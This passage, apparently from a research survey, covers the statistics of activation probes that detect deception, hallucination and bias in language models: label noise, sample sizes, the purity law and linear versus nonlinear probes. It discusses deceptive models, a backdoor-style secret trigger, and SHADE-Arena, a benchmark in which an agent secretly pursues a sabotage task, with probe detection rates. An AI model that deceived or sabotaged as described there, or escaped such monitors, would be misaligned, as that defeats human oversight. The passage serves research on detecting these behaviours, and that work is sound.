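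This study's two probes disagreed about fatal steps in the comparison reported earlier. At 8 billion parameters, the probe trained on final answers rated 81% of solutions with a fatal step as at least as likely right as wrong, compared with 47% of near misses. The probe trained on rollout rates did the reverse, giving that rating to a smaller share of solutions with a fatal step than of near misses. Some of this reversal probably comes from the labels, because a near miss by definition has a higher success rate at the last tested step. But the probes also differed in how they processed and weighted the steps and in their training schedule, so the study does not attribute the reversal to the labels alone.

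Rollout labels are noisy when there are few rollouts. A partial solution from which 20% of continuations succeed has a 41% chance of producing no success in four independent rollouts. The researchers collected two sets of rollouts. Using the smaller set, they placed 815 solutions in the fatal-step group, but the larger set led them to assign 84 of those a different type of failure. Success rates also depend on how the model samples. Each group of rollouts included one in which the model always picked its most probable token, so the average rate was not quite the success rate at the temperature used for the others. The researchers conclude that the highest score any predictor could reach on these labels is unknown.

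### Labels that need a judge

A program can usually check a mathematical answer, but a person or another model has to judge whether a response is deceptive. Suppose the judge flips each label at random with probability ν = 0.1. The measured Bayes error for the four prompts then rises from 0.175 to 0.24, and the best AUROC falls from 0.913 to 0.823, although the activations have not changed. Wrong test labels raise a probe's measured error in the same way.

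Disagreement among graders has the same effect if each label comes from one grader picked at random. Having two people grade each response helps measure the problem. If both make random, independent mistakes 10% of the time, they will disagree on 18% of responses. One can calculate ν = 0.1 from that rate and correct the Bayes error to 0.175. But mistakes the graders share do not show up as disagreement, and two language models with the same instructions may share many.

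Judges may also answer a slightly different question from the one that defined the labels. CIFAR-10's original labels largely reflect the search terms that found the full-size images, while the people who later supplied soft labels saw 32-by-32-pixel versions. The Bayes error estimated from their votes is higher than the published classifier's 0.05% error. Apart from sampling error, this would be impossible if the votes were the right soft labels. A judge who reads only the last message of an agent's run could cause the same problem.

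Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama show with a simple example that perfectly calibrated soft labels can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If two equally common classes don't overlap and every example has a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, but the estimate is 0.5 instead of 0.

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* proposes isotonic calibration as the remedy, which needs a true hard label as well as a soft label for each example. The method sorts the examples by soft label and finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the hard labels in squared error. If the hard labels in sorted order are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, that sequence is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, and averaging the smaller of each value and one minus that value gives 0.2. This equals the error rate of the best single cutoff on the original soft labels.

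The method therefore works only if the soft labels put the examples in the right order. A judge that is too cautious or too confident throughout can still preserve that order, but one that is harsher on some topics than others will not. The estimate will then tend to be too high. When the order is right, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes eight times as many examples. Random noise in the soft labels adds more error. On six real data sets with artificial label noise, isotonic calibration ranked between first and fifth of ten methods.

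For deception, the true hard labels are in doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a response qualifies depends on the model's beliefs and goals. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.

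Roleplay is another source of doubt. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, with descriptions of its posture and gaze. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. They take this as a sign that it was not lying about its identity.

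If graders disagree about such cases, the measured Bayes error goes up. A fixed rule, such as counting all roleplay as honest, would remove the disagreement, but the labels could still be wrong. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clear when the model states an intention to deceive, but Smith and colleagues warn that relying on them alone marks all unstated deception as honest. Repeated runs can then produce a precise, low estimate of Bayes error for labels that don't correctly identify deception. Changing the prompt may reveal more than repeating it, for example by altering what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

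### A high ceiling that no probe reaches

Even with perfect labels, a low Bayes error means only that some function of the activations predicts the behaviour well. It doesn't show which probe would do so, or whether any practical one would. If a model always picks its most probable token and a fixed rule labels the result, every soft label is 0 or 1, so the Bayes error is zero however well or badly a probe performs. It is also zero for the secret trigger described earlier, where a separate tool holds the key and no feasible probe does noticeably better than chance.

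The choice of reader also matters in ordinary models. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran each prompt ten times on the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think. They labelled each run with the share of the other runs that reached the same answer, then trained a copy of the model to predict this share from the text of a single run. The copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 given the same text. It did worse when they kept its original weights fixed and trained only a small network that reads its activations at all positions. The labels were the same and the text could still be identified from the fixed activations, so the poorer result reflects how much the small network could extract.

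## How many examples are needed before a weak score means anything?

A probe may score poorly because it had too few training examples, and a good probe may score poorly by chance if the test set is too small. Neither problem is evidence for or against overlap. The number of examples needed to rule out both problems depends on the dimension of the activations, the strength of the signal and the share of examples that carry it.

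### Why a perfect training score proves nothing

Suppose someone labels p points in N dimensions by tossing a coin for each. In 1965, Cover worked out how often a plane through the origin can separate the two classes. He assumed the points are in general position, meaning any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

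Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings that some plane can reproduce, and add one more point. Each of these labellings extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating plane can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) of the labellings. Therefore

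C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

A single point has two possible labels, so C(1, N) = 2. Solving the recursion and dividing by the 2^p possible labellings gives the probability that random labels on p points are separable, which equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 for up to N points and exactly one half for 2N points.

A linear probe also has a constant b, which acts like one more coordinate that equals 1 for every example, as Kuchelmeister (2024) explains in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*. Activations with 4,096 entries therefore count as 4,097 dimensions, and randomly labelled sets of up to 8,194 points have at least a 50% chance of being separable. The probability falls from 98.5% for 8,000 points to 1.2% for 8,400. With 4,000 training examples, a linear probe can classify them all correctly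 even if the activations contain no trace of deception, so a perfect training score can't be used to judge overlap.

Cover's value is also a lower limit. According to Kuchelmeister, Wagner and Welzl proved in 2001 that independent draws from other continuous distributions are at least as likely to be separable. For normally distributed activations whose labels depend on a single direction, Kuchelmeister's own theorem gives a number of examples beyond which separation is unlikely. If the best plane through the origin misclassifies 10% of examples in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem guarantees that the probability of separation is at most 5% only with about 134,000 examples or more, though the probability may fall that low with far fewer.

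Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They divide such data into components and show that most labellings stop being separable when the number of points reaches twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If all activations in a data set lay in one 500-dimensional subspace, the limit would be about 1,000 points instead of 8,194. The limit depends on the number of dimensions a component spans, which can be much larger than its own dimension, as when a one-dimensional curve winds through hundreds of dimensions.

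### How far chance can move a test score

Held-out examples avoid this problem, but a score on them still varies by chance. If a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, every ordering of the positives and negatives is equally likely. The AUROC then averages 0.5, and for m₁ positives and m₀ negatives without ties its variance is exactly

(m₁ + m₀ + 1)/(12m₁m₀).

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.058, so a score up to about 0.595 is consistent with chance at the one-sided 5% level. Precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller class, so 10 positives and 1,000 negatives give a larger standard deviation, 0.092, than 50 of each.

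A test this small also misses real signals. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 would exceed 0.595 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 206 test examples, half from each class, and detecting a true AUROC of 0.55 as often takes about 824. Better probes are hard to measure precisely too. If the classes are normal clouds with separation s = 1, the best AUROC is 0.760, but the ideal probe would score between about 0.67 and 0.85 on 95% of test sets with 50 examples of each class. Setting an alarm threshold that keeps false positives rare takes even more negative examples.

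Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They split the examples into, say, five parts, score each part with a probe trained on the other four, and pool the scores. The variance formula is then only approximate, because each example's label helps train the probes that score other examples. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured the effect by running their complete procedure on random noise. The standard deviation was 17–31% larger than the formula gives, and a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 7–11% of the time. Repeating the split five times and treating the results as independent raised the false-alarm rate to 22–37%.

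They correct for this by multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4, which raises the limit for 100 examples from 0.595 to 0.634. Without the correction, 24 tests on pure noise had an 83–95% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so anyone who searches through layers or behaviours for a score above chance will usually find one.

### Learning curves

A larger test set gives a more precise score for the existing probe, but doesn't show whether more training data would improve it. To find out, a researcher can train the probe on larger and larger subsets of the training data and score it on the same test set each time. The resulting learning curve approaches the score that this kind of probe would reach with unlimited data, and the distance between the current score and that limit reflects the estimation gap.

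The normal clouds show how large this gap can be. Take the earlier clouds with s = 2 in 4,096 dimensions and a difference-of-means probe trained on n examples of each class. Sampling noise adds about 2d/n to the squared length of the probe's weight vector, where d is the dimension, so the separation along that vector is only about s²/√(s² + 2d/n). The expected scores are:

| Examples of each class | AUROC |
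|---|---|
| 100 | 0.620 |
| 300 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 0.791 |
| 3,000 | 0.862 |
| 10,000 | 0.901 |
| Unlimited | 0.921 |

With 100 examples of each class, this probe looks weak even though its form is ideal for the data and the classes are fairly well separated.

Extrapolation usually means fitting a curve such as a − b/n^c, which levels off at a. Fitted to the scores at 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples, this curve levels off at about 0.94, slightly above the true limit. No such curve fits the first three scores, because the improvement is still speeding up on a logarithmic scale. With s = 1, the AUROC would rise only from 0.531 to 0.553 between 100 and 300 examples of each class. On a test set of a few hundred examples, that rise could easily look like a flat line at chance, and the researcher might stop before the score begins to climb towards 0.760.

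A curve that has truly levelled off shows that the estimation gap is small for that kind of probe, but another kind might still score higher. For example, a linear probe would level off at 0.760 on the earlier clouds with XOR coordinates, even though those clouds don't overlap.

Comparing training and test loss can help show whether more examples would improve a weak score. When a probe is fitted by minimising its training loss, the best loss its family can reach lies, on average, between its training loss and its test loss. If the two are close, more data will hardly help. However, when there are fewer examples than the limit from Cover's theorem, the training loss of an unpenalised linear probe can fall to practically zero, which makes it useless as a lower estimate of the best loss.

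Hai and Li prove that the gap between training and test error is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, if the length of the weight vector is capped. Four times the data would therefore halve the bound. In their experiments, the gap in AUROC shrank only in proportion to n^(−0.09), so doubling the data reduced it by about 6%. The training AUROC stayed close to 1 throughout. A stronger penalty on large weights made the gap shrink faster, with exponents between −0.29 and −0.37.

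### An unbiased model or an underpowered test?

Hai and Li study probes that detect demographic information, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. In their opening example, an auditor's probe gets an AUROC of 1.0 on matched pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The same probe scores 0.70 on text where 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer demographic markers. The auditor has to decide whether the 0.55 means that the model is unbiased or that the test had too little power (the probability of detecting a signal that exists).

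Their model of the data has three normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. A fraction α of the examples, called the purity, carry evidence of their labels. The activations of these marked examples come from one of two distributions, depending on the label, and the means of these two distributions have separation s. The other examples are neutral, and their activations come from the third distribution whatever their label. Its mean is halfway between the other two.

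To find the best AUROC, draw one positive and one negative example. Both carry a marker with probability α², and the best probe then ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). With probability 2α(1 − α) only one does, which leaves half the separation. Otherwise both are neutral and the ranking is a coin toss. Adding these up gives the purity law:

best AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

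For s = 2, the best AUROC is 0.921 when every example carries a marker and 0.647 when 30% do. An s of 0.53 with a marker in every example could also give 0.647. You therefore can't tell from a weak AUROC whether the signal is faint in every example or clearer in a minority of them.

The law limits nonlinear probes as well. Let v be the ideal linear score, measured from the midpoint and equal to (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant. Dividing both class densities by the density of the neutral cloud gives

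P₁(h)/P₀(h) = [αe^(v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α] / [αe^(−v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α].

As v increases, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so ordering examples by v is the same as ordering them by the likelihood ratio, and no detector can rank them better. A low score caused by low purity is therefore real overlap, which a neural network can't remove.

When s is very large, the best AUROC becomes ½ + α(2 − α)/2, or 0.755 at a purity of 0.3. This is the earlier upper bound from total variation distance, with TV = α. The neutral examples have the same distribution in both classes, so TV can't exceed α and the bound holds for clouds of any shape.

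Deception data may be diluted in only one class. Suppose all honest responses look neutral, and only a fraction α = 0.3 of the responses labelled deceptive contain any trace of deception. The best AUROC is then αΦ(s/√2) + (1 − α)/2, which is 0.626 for s = 2 and at most 0.65 for any s. The original law would overstate what a probe could achieve on such data.

### The detectability threshold

Combining the purity law with the chance variation of AUROC gives the number of test examples needed to detect a signal. For a weak signal and a test set of n examples, half from each class, Hai and Li's threshold is

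α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n),

where z₁ sets the rate of false alarms and z₂ the power. At the one-sided 5% level with 80% power, they add up to 2.49. The threshold shrinks like 1/√n, so detecting half the purity takes four times as many examples. The table uses the exact purity law instead of the weak-signal formula, at the same level and power.

| Purity | Best AUROC, s = 2 | Test examples | Best AUROC, very large s | Test examples |
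|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.647 | 95 | 0.755 | 32 |
| 0.10 | 0.551 | 790 | 0.595 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 0.526 | 3,100 | 0.549 | 870 |

These numbers are for a researcher who already has the best possible probe. On artificial data, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical purity to detect the signal half the time. At a fixed purity, they would need about four to six times as many examples. Cross-validation with the factor of 1.4 would nearly double the requirement.

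Hai and Li claim that no audit can distinguish a probe's output from chance below the threshold, but their proof covers only tests based on AUROC. With s = 10, a purity of 5% and 100 test examples of each class, about five positives and five negatives carry a marker, and the best probe scores them roughly five standard deviations above or below the rest. The AUROC would average 0.549, which is below the 5% significance limit of 0.567, so the test would usually miss the signal. Yet the ten outlying scores would all match their labels by luck about one time in a thousand. A researcher who looks at the most extreme scores could therefore find a signal that AUROC misses, as Michel and Näf did by raising the cutoff of their random forest.

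Another of the paper's requirements, that the number of examples n must be at least d/ε² to reach an error of ε, is much too strict. Here d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally. With d = 6 and ε = 0.05, the formula requires 2,400 examples. But the proof shows only that 0.0056·√(d/n) must not exceed ε, and with that constant included, the requirement is less than one example. The proof supports the 1/√n rate for the hardest cases but gives no useful minimum number of examples.

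### Six models and four kinds of bias

Hai and Li tested the theory on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of gender, race, religion and age, they inserted opposite markers, such as "man" and "woman", into 340 sentence contexts. They also wrote neutral versions with "person" or "individual" and labelled these at random. They trained linear probes on middle-layer activations averaged over tokens, and kept sentences from the same context in the same cross-validation fold.

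When every sentence contained a marker, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and bias. With 300 sentences and a purity of 0.3, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, always significantly above chance. The purity law predicted a ceiling of about 0.755 for every combination. Hai and Li attribute the gap of 0.03–0.08 to training on a finite sample, and a fitted probe can be expected to perform somewhat worse than the best possible one. Averaged across nine levels of purity, the prediction's error had a median of 0.015 over the 24 combinations and a maximum of 0.048, for gender in BERT.

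The predicted curve hardly depends on s when s is above about 6.6, and the measured separations were between 8 and 40. The curve therefore follows almost entirely from the share of sentences with random labels, which the researchers chose, although they describe the whole curve as predicted from one measurement of s. The agreement shows that the probes came close to the limit set by the experiment's design, and it would look much the same if the clouds were not normally distributed.

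The measured s predicted which probes would do better. At a purity of 0.3, its rank correlation with the AUROC was 0.85. The ceiling was nearly the same in every case, so larger separations probably narrowed the estimation gap by making the right direction easier to learn from 300 sentences. An index calculated without labels, from how strongly the activations vary along their main direction, did not reliably rank the probes at a given purity.

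The choice of layer mattered only in the mixed data. In GPT-2 Small and BERT, the best layer was never the last one, and it scored 0.9 to 6 percentage points higher than the last layer.

### Nonlinear probes and the curvature limit

Hai and Li expected nonlinear probes to help in one situation, where the activations lie near a sphere of radius R. Two points a distance r apart along the sphere's surface are 2R·sin(r/(2R)) apart in a straight line, which is at most 2R. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance, so its AUROC can't exceed about Φ(√2·R/σ), where σ is the spread within each class along that line. If σ equals R, the limit is 0.921. In theory, a nonlinear probe that measures distances along the surface could do better.

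The simulation added noise in every direction. With r = 1.5 and R = 0.5, even a detector that knew the sphere and both class centres scored 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe. Noise of this kind around two points produces roughly two normal distributions, for which a linear probe is already the best detector. Knowing the sphere would help only if the noise followed its surface. No result on the six language models uses the curvature limit, because the curvature estimates were too rough.

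They also compared probes on the real activations, again with 300 sentences, at purities of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Switching from the linear probe to a kernel probe, which classifies an example by its similarity to training examples, changed the AUROC by a median of −0.068. Switching to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, changed it by a median of −0.015. Across the 72 comparisons, the kernel probe never improved the AUROC by more than 0.005. The MLP did so in four, three of them on BERT, with a largest gain of 0.035.

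At this sample size, the extra flexibility hurt scores more than it helped. This doesn't rule out nonlinear signals in the activations. In the 24 comparisons with a purity of 1, the linear probe already scored 1.000, so no improvement was possible. At a purity of 0.3, the ceiling allowed a gain of at most 0.08. The labels also depended on single words, which a linear probe can easily detect, whereas a behaviour such as deception might involve a combination of features like the XOR pattern.

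### How far the assumptions hold

The purity law was accurate to within 0.006 on artificial normal clouds, which were built to satisfy its assumptions. The real activations provided little test of the normality assumption, for the reason already given.

The assumption that neutral examples lie halfway between the classes clearly failed in two cases, religion in GPT-2 Medium and in GPT-2 Large. In both, the neutral cloud lay slightly beyond the centre of one marked cloud along the direction that best separates the classes. Hai and Li give a formula for such offsets and suggest that their effects partly cancel, but with the measured values the formula gives AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.57 along that direction. The probes scored 0.722 and 0.716, so they had probably found another direction, along which the neutral sentences did lie between the classes. The general limit of 0.755 still applied,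 but the argument that a linear score is the best possible one depends on the neutral examples lying at the midpoint.

Artificial sentence pairs also exaggerate the separation. When a language model paraphrased the pairs, the AUROC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000, but the measured separation, s, fell by around half. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, s fell from 8.3 to 2.8, which lowers the predicted ceiling at a purity of 0.3 from 0.754 to about 0.69. The method of estimating s matters even more. With 300 examples in 768 dimensions and no true separation, the usual plug-in estimate of s was 3.24. Hai and Li reduced this estimate to 0.50 by estimating the difference between the means on separate halves of the data.

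Neutral sentences may carry a signal too. A probe trained only on sentences with gender markers could tell stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones in the neutral sentences, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.87. This did not affect the main results because the neutral sentences were labelled at random. When about three quarters of the neutral labels matched the stereotype instead, the AUROC at very low purity stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 rather than falling to 0.5. Counting explicit markers in ordinary text can therefore understate the available signal, and a probe that uses stereotypes can score above the law's prediction. Deception may have no marker words to count, so a researcher would first need another way to judge which responses contain any evidence of it.

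## When does a larger or wider-reading probe recover the signal?

A researcher who has enough examples and still gets a weak score can make the probe more flexible, for instance by replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network that reads the same activations. This can shrink the approximation gap but doesn't change the Bayes error. Letting the probe read more tokens or layers replaces P₀ and P₁ with new distributions. This can raise the best achievable performance but can't lower it, because a detector can ignore the extra activations. Published comparisons often make both changes at once, so a higher score doesn't show whether the old activations lacked the signal or the old probe couldn't use it.

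A decoder-only model's last activation almost surely identifies the text so far, so earlier tokens give a probe no new information. Adding them can reduce the overlap at the probe's resolution but not the exact Bayes error. Later tokens can add information, so including them can reduce the Bayes error too, as in the earlier example of a probe that reads the opening of an answer.

### Averaging over tokens and layers

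Suppose a probe gives each of 16 tokens a score, the scores in each class are normally distributed with separation s = 0.5, and the scores of different tokens are independent within a class. Averaging the 16 scores multiplies the separation by √16 = 4, raising s to 2. The best AUROC rises from Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.638 to Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, and the Bayes error falls from 0.401 to 0.159. A more flexible classifier could not achieve this using only a single token's score.

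Real tokens in one response are correlated, though. If every pair of scores has correlation r within each class, the average of n scores has separation

sₙ = s·√(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)).

With r = 0.2, the 16 tokens are equivalent to four independent tokens, which gives sₙ = 1 and an AUROC of 0.760. Longer responses hardly help, because sₙ never exceeds s/√r, which keeps the AUROC of the average below 0.785. With r = 0.5, 16 tokens give an AUROC of 0.686, and the limit is 0.691.

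Averaging can also weaken a signal. If one token has s = 2 and the other 15 carry no signal, the average has s = 0.5, and the AUROC drops from 0.921 for that token alone to 0.638. Some wide-reading probes therefore use attention, which learns how much weight to give each token. A learned weighting can also subtract noise that an uninformative token shares with an informative one, but it has more parameters to fit.

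Layers depend on each other even more than tokens do, because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained logistic regression probes to detect hallucinated answers in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best single layer had a mean AUROC of 0.952, and averaging the predictions from the five layers that did best in cross-validation raised this to 0.954. If those five layers were equally good and their scores were normally distributed, such a small gain would imply a correlation of about 0.97 between their errors. Averaging the predictions from all layers gave 0.944, which is lower than the best single layer.

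A probe on the middle layer alone scored 0.941, but a probe on the joined activations of an early, a middle and a late layer scored only 0.870. Reading more layers cannot lower the best score a probe could reach, so the drop probably reflects the difficulty of fitting three times as many weights to the same examples.

### Polynomials as the next step after linear probes

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use a symmetry to narrow the many ways of making a probe more flexible to a short list. Suppose two language models give identical output scores for every text. Each computes these scores by multiplying its final activation h by a matrix Λ, so Λ₁h₁ = Λ₂h₂. If the columns of Λ₂ are linearly independent, h₂ is a fixed linear function of h₁. This function is invertible if the columns of Λ₁ are also independent and the activations span the whole space. If the output layers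 also add constants, the relation can include a shift, which makes it affine: h₂ = Ah₁ + c.

Nothing in the models' behaviour favours either set of coordinates. Lee and Kondor therefore require that, for any invertible affine change of coordinates, each probe in a family has a counterpart in the same family that gives the same scores in the new coordinates. To keep the probes shallow, they also require every probe to be a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. They prove that the only families meeting both requirements, apart from the one containing only the zero function, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree in the entries of h.

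A degree-1 polynomial probe is a linear probe. A degree-2 probe adds products of two entries, which is enough for the XOR layout because |x − y| = x + y − 2xy when x and y are each 0 or 1. For activations with 4,096 entries, a full degree-2 probe has about 8.4 million coefficients, and a linear probe has 4,097. Lee and Kondor use a smaller degree-2 probe, with about 12,300 coefficients, that multiplies two linear scores and adds a third. On a task that tests agreement between tokens, this smaller probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

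The theorem doesn't rule out neural-network probes. A network with one hidden layer of fixed width also meets the symmetry requirement, since its first layer can absorb any affine change. It fails only the requirement about weighted sums, because adding two such networks generally produces a wider one. The degree-2 probes that take less compute fail that requirement for the same reason. The symmetry argument covers only the final layer, while most behaviour probes read the middle of the network. The argument's practical use is to suggest an order for adding flexibility, starting with products of two entries and then adding products of three.

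Even when a family of probes has this symmetry, the training method may not, because the usual penalty on large weights depends on the choice of coordinates. When Lee and colleagues whitened the activations to give every direction the same variance, the AUROC of their penalised logistic regression fell from 0.952 to 0.790. Whitening does not change the ceiling or the score of the best linear probe, so almost all of the drop came from the estimation gap. This fits their explanation that whitening amplifies noise in directions that hardly vary.

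### Hallucination probes that gained little from flexibility

The models in the study by Lee and colleagues did not write the answers. Three benchmarks supplied factual and hallucinated responses to each prompt, and the probes read the activation at the last token. These are the AUROCs at the best layer, averaged over nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
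| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

The neural network's score differed from that of logistic regression by at most 0.002 in every combination.

Lee and colleagues wanted to know why the difference of means did so much worse than logistic regression. The difference of means ignores correlations, which may matter but be hard to estimate in about 4,000 dimensions. Alternatively, the two classes may differ in a more complicated way than their means. Linear discriminant analysis uses the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which accounts for correlations through the shared covariance Σ but does poorly when the estimate Σ̂ is noisy. Shrinkage replaces Σ̂ with (1 − λ)Σ̂ + λcI, where I is the identity matrix, c is the average variance and λ is between 0 and 1. Linear discriminant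 analysis with shrinkage uses only the class means and the shared covariance, and it closed 0.086 of the 0.118 gap, or 73%. They conclude that most of the apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating the covariance. They attribute the remaining 0.032 to either non-normal distributions or a side effect of logistic regression's penalty.

The first three probes in the table are all linear, so nonlinear structure can't account for any of the rise from 0.834 to 0.952. The shrinkage result shows that correlations between entries matter. Only the neural network tests for nonlinear structure, and it detected no signal beyond what logistic regression detected.

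They also removed the direction of the mean difference from the activations, and the AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as confirmation that the direction is necessary, but the result is guaranteed for logistic regression, even if a perfect nonlinear signal remains. Removing the direction makes the two class means equal, so the loss is lowest with all weights at zero, as in the XOR layout.

How the researchers fitted a probe mattered more than its form. On instruction-tuned versions of the three models, making the penalty 1,000 times stronger raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957. A published design with a two-layer neural network scored 0.919 on the original models, well below the penalised linear probe. The best flexibility also depended on the amount of data. A probe restricted to three directions beat logistic regression on the full activations with 200 examples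 or fewer, but did worse with 500 or more.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found the same pattern in three models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. A linear probe and a network with two hidden layers differed by at most 0.01 in AUROC on all 12 combinations of model and data set, and by at most 0.005 on ten. But on six of the 12, the linear probe already scored at least 0.997, so the network had almost no room to improve. Each data set also had only 400 items, with about 280 for training and 80 for testing. A network can't learn much about products of entries from 280 examples in 4,096 dimensions. With 80 test items, an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, although comparing two probes on the same items is more precise.

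On Aiersilan's artificial true and false statements, the linear and network probes both had AUROCs of at least 0.998, but the linear probe's accuracy was 91–96% and the network's was 98–99%. An AUROC that close to 1 means that some threshold would have separated the classes almost perfectly. The linear probe was less accurate because its threshold was badly placed, but a researcher comparing only accuracies could conclude that it had missed nonlinear structure.

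Hai and Li's kernel probes and neural networks also rarely beat linear probes. All three studies used supplied text labelled by the researchers or a benchmark, so their results may not carry over to behaviour in text that a model writes itself.

### Larger and wider probes that did better

A larger probe did help in *Auditing the Judge*, where Gulati and Wunder (2026) asked three language models whether their own answers to mathematics problems were correct. The probes predicted correctness from the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, at the last position before the model's verdict. By default, they read the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong answers on the training data. Gulati and Wunder compared a neural network with logistic regression across 84 settings, varying the number of heads, the penalty and the size of the network, and the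 network did better in all of them. With the best setting for each kind of probe, the network still led by 0.054 to 0.156 in AUROC.

They don't attribute this lead to nonlinearity alone, because the two kinds of probe differed in other ways. The network's score was an average over five separately trained networks, while logistic regression was a single fit. The probes also differed in their training algorithm, their penalty and how they compensated for the rarer class. The strongest penalty Gulati and Wunder tried for logistic regression was 50 times weaker than the one Lee and colleagues found best for vectors of similar length. Strengthening the penalty raised Lee and colleagues' scores by 0.02 to 0.03, so the weaker penalty might explain part of the lead but probably not all of it.

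The linear probe also kept improving as Gulati and Wunder added heads, while the network's score stayed flat. This suggests that reading more heads partly made up for the linear probe's lack of flexibility, because it could find in other heads some of what the network extracted from a few. Gulati and Wunder expect still more heads to narrow the gap between the two.

*Telling FIBS* increases both the flexibility of the probe and the amount of input it reads, using about 153,000 training examples of true and false statements. Its linear probe and its neural network with 256 hidden units read only the last token of the final answer, with a separate probe for each of six layers. Two wider-reading probes take in every token of the final question and answer at all six layers at once. The covariance probe reduces each token's activations to a short vector and classifies the text from the mean and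 covariance of these vectors across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

On held-out examples from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the AUROCs were 0.925 for the linear probe, 0.956 for the neural network, 0.997 for the covariance probe and 0.998 for the axial probe. The linear probe and the neural network read the same activations, so the gain from 0.925 to 0.956 is a fair measure of the effect of flexibility. The further gain to 0.997 can't be due simply to more parameters, because the covariance probe has fewer (3.2 million) than the six neural networks together (6.3 million).

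The comparison also mixes the effect of input span with other differences between the probes. The covariance probe uses products of activations, so it differs from the linear probe in form as well as in what it reads, and the study has no linear probe with the wider span. The single-token figures are averages over layers, while the wider probes combine the layers. The single-token probes were also probably undertrained. In 43 of the 48 settings tried, their best result came at the very end of training, and their loss was still falling at the highest learning rate.

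The table compares results for two other large models. The held-out examples resemble the training data. The detection rates are for SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent secretly pursues a second task alongside the user's. The thresholds for these rates flag 1% of the harmless steps.

| Probe | Kimi K3, held-out AUROC | Kimi K3, detection rate | Nemotron-3 Ultra, held-out AUROC | Nemotron-3 Ultra, detection rate |
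|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.923 | 16.4% | 0.969 | 45.6% |
| Neural network | 0.917 | 30.5% | 0.982 | 39.2% |
| Covariance | 0.999 | 64.5% | 0.998 | 29.1% |
| Axial | 0.999 | 61.2% | 0.999 | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the wider probes caught about four times as many sabotage steps as the linear one. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught the most, although it had the lowest AUROC on held-out examples. A wider probe can fit more patterns specific to its training data, so its advantage on held-out examples may disappear on a different kind of text.

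### When several probes level off at the same score

Researchers sometimes argue that if a linear probe, a neural network and perhaps a third kind of probe all level off at the same score, the classes must overlap. The agreement is some evidence of overlap, because when two classes overlap heavily in the activations, every well-trained probe that is flexible enough will score near the same ceiling. If a network that could have learned a much more complicated rule scores no better than a linear probe, that also counts against the simplest kinds of structure a linear probe would miss, such as XOR.

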